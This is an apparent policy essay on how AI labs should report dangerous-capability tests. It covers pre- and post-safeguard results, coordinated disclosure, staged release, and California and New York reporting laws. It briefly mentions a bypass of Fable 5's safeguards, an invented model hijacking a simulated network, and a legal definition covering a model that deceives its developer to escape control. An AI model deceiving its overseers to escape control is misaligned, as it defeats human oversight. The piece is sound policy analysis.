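*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI evaluations, estimates that most papers could give the essential details of a test in about 500 characters, or two sentences. These details are the exact model version, whether the model used its reasoning mode, and how broad a claim the result supports. For a hacking test, a lab should add whether the safeguards were on, whether anyone was defending the network, and how many attempts failed. It should put all these details beside the headline result, because people quote headlines much more often than appendices.

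*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a longer checklist for chemical and biological tests. It covers the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the scores of human experts, and what result would have changed the lab's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the lab gives it to an independent body, which adds a statement to the report.

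Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the checklist. Of the 23 criteria they considered, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully explaining how testers got the best performance out of the model. The reports came out before the checklist, so the labs had not ignored it.

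Better reporting can make a model look more dangerous by correcting a falsely reassuring result, and advocates of an arms race could use the correction. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, though the human scores on one test came from a harder version. OpenAI's report showed no progress on a virology test, with both o3 and the older o1 scoring 59%, but on a harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

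Labs also need to word reports of failed tests carefully. In one hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better tools from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart use this example to argue that a test can show what a model can do but not what it can't. A lab should therefore write "failed in ten attempts with these tools" rather than "cannot". In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they also want developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, unless doing so would alert attackers to a new threat.

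Research on health news suggests that wording matters. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* describes a study of 462 British university press releases, in which 82% of the news articles about accurate releases were also accurate, and 81% of the articles about exaggerated releases were also exaggerated. Earlier findings, which Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) set out to check in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, suggested that exaggerated releases did not get more coverage either. These are correlations from another field, and careful wording can't help when there is no public document to quote, as with the classified test that Senator Mark Warner described.

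### Results before and after safeguards

A model with its safeguards off may be able to do things that a customer can't get it to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs should report test results from both before and after safeguards are added. The earlier results approximate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work.

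Bowen and colleagues' survey found that few labs had reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from versions that rarely refused requests, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests. These models are now old, so the survey doesn't show what labs do today.

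Bowen and colleagues also tested four models on chemistry. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions to estimate what each model knew, then turned some of the questions into 39 dangerous-sounding requests and counted how often each model helped.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
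| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount, but GPT-4o was much more willing to share it. A report with only one of the two columns would not have shown this. The study is small, and 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough for the models to answer anyway. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the cut-offs for an unsafe model arbitrary.

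Some people object that one result can be enough, because a model that can't help with a weapon even when its safeguards are off may be safe to release regardless of the second test's result. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second test still shows whether the safeguards would hold on a stronger model.

Reporting results both with and without safeguards would also make race arguments easier to check. Someone who warns that criminals can already use a model needs the result with safeguards on, while someone who fears that China will steal it needs the result with them off. In the June dispute over Fable 5, the most useful figure would have been how much hacking ability the bypass unlocked.

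This kind of reporting requires the lab to make a version of the model without safeguards, which somebody could steal. Rivals can also learn from that version's results how good the underlying model is. As a minimum, Bowen and colleagues would accept a report of whether the model crossed a danger threshold, with the details going to a government testing body. That gives rivals less information, but it also gives journalists a frightening label such as "Critical" without the conditions that explain it.

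### Comparisons, countries and export controls

A lab should compare its model with others that people can already use, especially the best one that anyone can download. The comparison shows how much danger the new model adds and whether withholding it would keep attackers from doing anything they can't already do. It doesn't show which lab or country is winning, since one test isn't enough to rank them.

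It is hard to report dangerous capabilities without feeding the race at least a little. A reader can turn any comparison into a ranking, and a small gap may lead a rival to hurry, especially a rival that could not have tested the model on its own.

Omitting a country's name can also mislead. A company under attack needs to know whether the attacker is probably a foreign intelligence service. A sensible rule is to name a country when the finding is about what that country did, and to leave it out when the finding is only about what a model can do.

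When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it wrote that AI hacking could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies" and called the problem a security priority for democratic states. Both points are reasonable, but they add rivalry between countries to a warning about software. Anthropic has argued for an American lead at greater length in a separate policy paper, which is a better place for that argument.

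Keeping policy out of technical reports has a limited effect. Anthropic left chips out of its 2025 report on Chinese hackers, but soon cited the report in a call for tighter chip controls. Readers consider a lab's technical reports and policy papers together, and Chinese state media have criticised Anthropic's policy papers directly. Separating the two mainly lets people accept a test result without accepting the policy. It would be wrong for the lab to use that separation to hide what it was lobbying for.

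### One announcement written in two ways

Suppose an invented lab called Larch has tested a new model, Larch 4, and knows the following:

- With safeguards off, the model took full control of a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network.
- When a security team was watching, it failed all 10 times.
- With safeguards on and nobody defending, it succeeded once in 10 attempts.
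- The best model that anyone can download succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the undefended network, and no other model did better.
- Every successful attack used a flaw for which a fix already exists.

Larch could announce this in a way that invites race arguments:

> Larch 4 can seize control of an entire company network, and no other model we tested did as well. A hostile state could use it to cripple our hospitals and banks. Democracies must keep their lead. We urge Congress to close the loopholes that let China buy advanced chips.

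It could also write this:

> With its safeguards off, Larch 4 took full control of an undefended simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It failed all 10 attempts when a security team was watching, but a more skilled user might succeed. With safeguards on, it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts against the undefended network. The best model that anyone can download succeeded in 3 of 10, so attackers may already have some of this ability. Every successful attack used a flaw that has a fix. This week, companies should install the fixes listed below.

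The first version contains no false statement about the test. The table explains what changed in the second.

| Change | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the safeguards, the missing defenders and the failures | Readers can see which attacks the result is evidence about. | The text is longer, and people may still quote only the first sentence. |
| Replaces "no other model did as well" with a score | With 10 attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. | A rival learns how close it is. |
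| Replaces "a hostile state" with "attackers" | The test did not involve any country. | Officials may overlook a real threat from a state. |
| Says what companies should do | Readers can act without waiting for a new law or a better model. | Attackers also learn which flaws to try first. |
| Removes the request about chips | The test has no bearing on chip exports. | Larch loses a chance to argue for a policy it may sincerely support. |

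The sentence about a more skilled user matters because ten failures are weak evidence of safety. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten in about 6% of such tests.

The lab should also be ready to correct misquotations. The correction to Warner's claim about Mythos took 12 days, too late to stop the claim from spreading, whereas Anthropic corrected its own error about the Chinese hackers' speed after one day. A lab can prepare by naming someone to answer questions and publishing a short list of what the test does not show. But corrections draw more attention to the original claim, and secrecy rules may prevent them when the test is classified.

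### Telling defenders first

Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell its maker privately and publish only once a fix is ready. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a similar system for dangerous abilities in AI models, developed through interviews with 66 experts.

A "finder", such as a lab or an outside tester, would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably in the American government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report was and pass it to "defenders", who could be government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make synthetic DNA. The public would learn of the capability later.

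In one hypothetical scenario, a lab discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells a coordinator, which alerts the cyber agency CISA. CISA confirms the result while the lab tightens its security. Agencies and the lab then use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks do little damage.

O'Brien and colleagues say the delay helps only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. The delay therefore offers little protection once people can download such a model. Labs also fear that the government might leak their secrets, and that sharing results with competitors might break competition law.

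Even if the system kept a finding from rivals, the finding could still feed the race. O'Brien and colleagues list new export controls and intelligence gathering on foreign programmes among the ways a government could respond. An official who receives a secret report might also want to keep the ability for spying. O'Brien and colleagues do suggest ways to reassure other countries, such as a credible signal that the government won't turn the ability into a weapon, but the government would have to tell those countries something to reassure them.

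In Ding's model of two competing labs, a confidential channel lowered the risk of an accident much more than public warnings alone. The model leaves out a drawback of secrecy, which is that voters and independent experts can't challenge decisions they don't know about. Secrecy can also alert a rival, as when the absence of physics papers convinced Georgy Flerov that America was building a bomb.

Labs could limit these drawbacks by setting a publication date when they submit the private report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish a timeline of who received the results and when, and explain how they handle unreported tests. A lab could follow this proposal without revealing the attack method. It would have to postpone publication if a fix took longer than expected, and labs might use that as an excuse for delay.

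### Staged release and the Stimson Center's objection

A lab can also give access to the model itself in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to add organisations in America and abroad, and to give many more of them similar abilities for specific defensive tasks. It hoped to create "a permanent advantage for defenders".

The hard part is deciding when defenders have done enough. If a lab waits for the slowest organisations to install updates, it may never release the model. A fixed release date is easier to enforce, but it may come before hospitals and water companies are ready.

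The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) criticizes limits on access more broadly, arguing that they concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. It also raises the concern that they take money and attention away from repairing systems, and notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June gives some support to the argument about power. Anthropic sent certain requests to an older model and told users when it did so, unless a request looked like an attempt to copy Fable 5. Researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic began telling users about those switches too.

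Stimson also argues that restrictions don't last. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that an open model with Mythos's abilities will appear within a year. That is a good reason not to treat restriction as a permanent solution, but the delay could be very useful to defenders. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. A government can also both limit access and pay for repairs, so the conflict over money is a political choice.

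Race arguments appear in this criticism too. Stimson warns that America will lose global influence to China if it doesn't offer good open models, so a policy can widen access and still be part of the contest between countries.

### Publishing with an outside tester

A lab has a commercial interest in how its results look, so it can ask an outside tester such as Britain's AISI to publish them. Two labs with similar models could also publish together, which would make it harder for either to present the result as its own victory.

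Outside testers need time and access, which labs don't always give them. Government testers face political pressure, as the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing suggests. A government may also prefer to publish results that make a rival's models look bad. Joint publication by testers from several countries would reduce this political influence, but each additional government could delay the report or weaken its wording.

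### What the law already requires

Two American state laws limit how much large labs can keep secret. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took very large amounts of computing to train.

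The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Information | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| How the lab manages catastrophic risks | Public | Public |
| Summary of risk assessments and their results for a new model | Public by the day of release | Public by the day of release |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the lab | Confidential, normally every three months | Confidential, normally every three months |
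| Critical safety incident | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours |

A restricted release probably doesn't exempt a lab from publishing. Both laws count a model as released once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos to repair their own software, which looks like ordinary use. A lab that keeps a model entirely to itself doesn't have to publish and only has to send the state confidential summaries.

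The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, since nobody was hurt.

The laws leave labs a lot of freedom over wording. They require summaries, but the summaries don't have to include test conditions, results with safeguards off, or comparisons with other models. A lab may also remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

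Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. A lab could break this rule by playing down a serious danger or, in principle, by exaggerating one. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

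### The case for blunt warnings

Careful wording can hide a real danger. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients faced a higher risk of heart problems. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's misleading research. A company that wants to reassure people about its own product deserves suspicion, even if it says it wants to avoid an arms race.

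Blunt warnings also reach people who will never read a system card. The manager of a small hospital may ignore a page of test conditions but act on "install this update today". Voters also deserve plain language, because a lab that builds a dangerous model exposes them to a risk they did not choose. If labs tone down every finding, a legislator may reasonably conclude that nothing urgent has happened.

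However, legislators may need details about a danger as well as a warning. In a 2024 interview that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Representative Ted Lieu said that a general fear of advanced models was not enough for him to write a law. He wanted to know which specific danger the law should prevent.

A lab can warn bluntly about a harm without invoking the AI race. "This model can take over a poorly defended company network by itself, and you should update your systems now" is alarming and specific, but it doesn't mention who is ahead. If a lab has to choose between understating a serious danger and giving hawks a useful quotation, it should state the danger, because people can argue against a bad policy later but can't prepare for a threat they haven't heard about.

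### Which measures have people tested?

Nobody has shown that any of these measures reduces racing. Some have been in use for years, but that doesn't show how they affect rivals.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Conditions and caveats beside the result | Studies of health news link accurate press releases to accurate articles. |
| Reporting checklist | Researchers compared three lab reports with it and found gaps. |
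| Results before and after safeguards | OpenAI has published both, and a study of four models shows that they can differ. |
| No rankings, and a named protective action | Reasoned proposals |
| Export-control advocacy in separate documents | Anthropic's 2025 espionage report left it out, but the report still became an argument about chips. |
| Quick corrections | After the correction about Mythos, most main headlines examined used milder verbs. |
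| Coordinated disclosure of AI abilities | Interviews, invented scenarios and a similar practice for software flaws |
| Staged release | Anthropic and OpenAI have done it, but nobody can see what an open release would have caused. |
| Publication by outside testers | AISI does it regularly. |
| Legal reporting duties | California's law is less than a year old, and New York's has not started. |

Researchers could test how the wording of a finding affects news coverage. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 312 health press releases from nine press offices. They matched the headlines and claims in some releases to the strength of the evidence, added an explicit caveat to others, made both changes to a third group, and used the rest as a control group. AI labs publish far too few major findings for a trial of that size, but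 researchers could give journalists different versions of the same invented finding and compare the articles they write.

A lab doesn't need to wait for such a trial before adding two sentences about test conditions. They take almost no effort to write and make the report more accurate whether or not they affect the race. Keeping a finding secret or a model restricted for months burdens people outside the lab much more, so a lab that does either should explain how defenders will use the time and when the secrecy or restriction will end.
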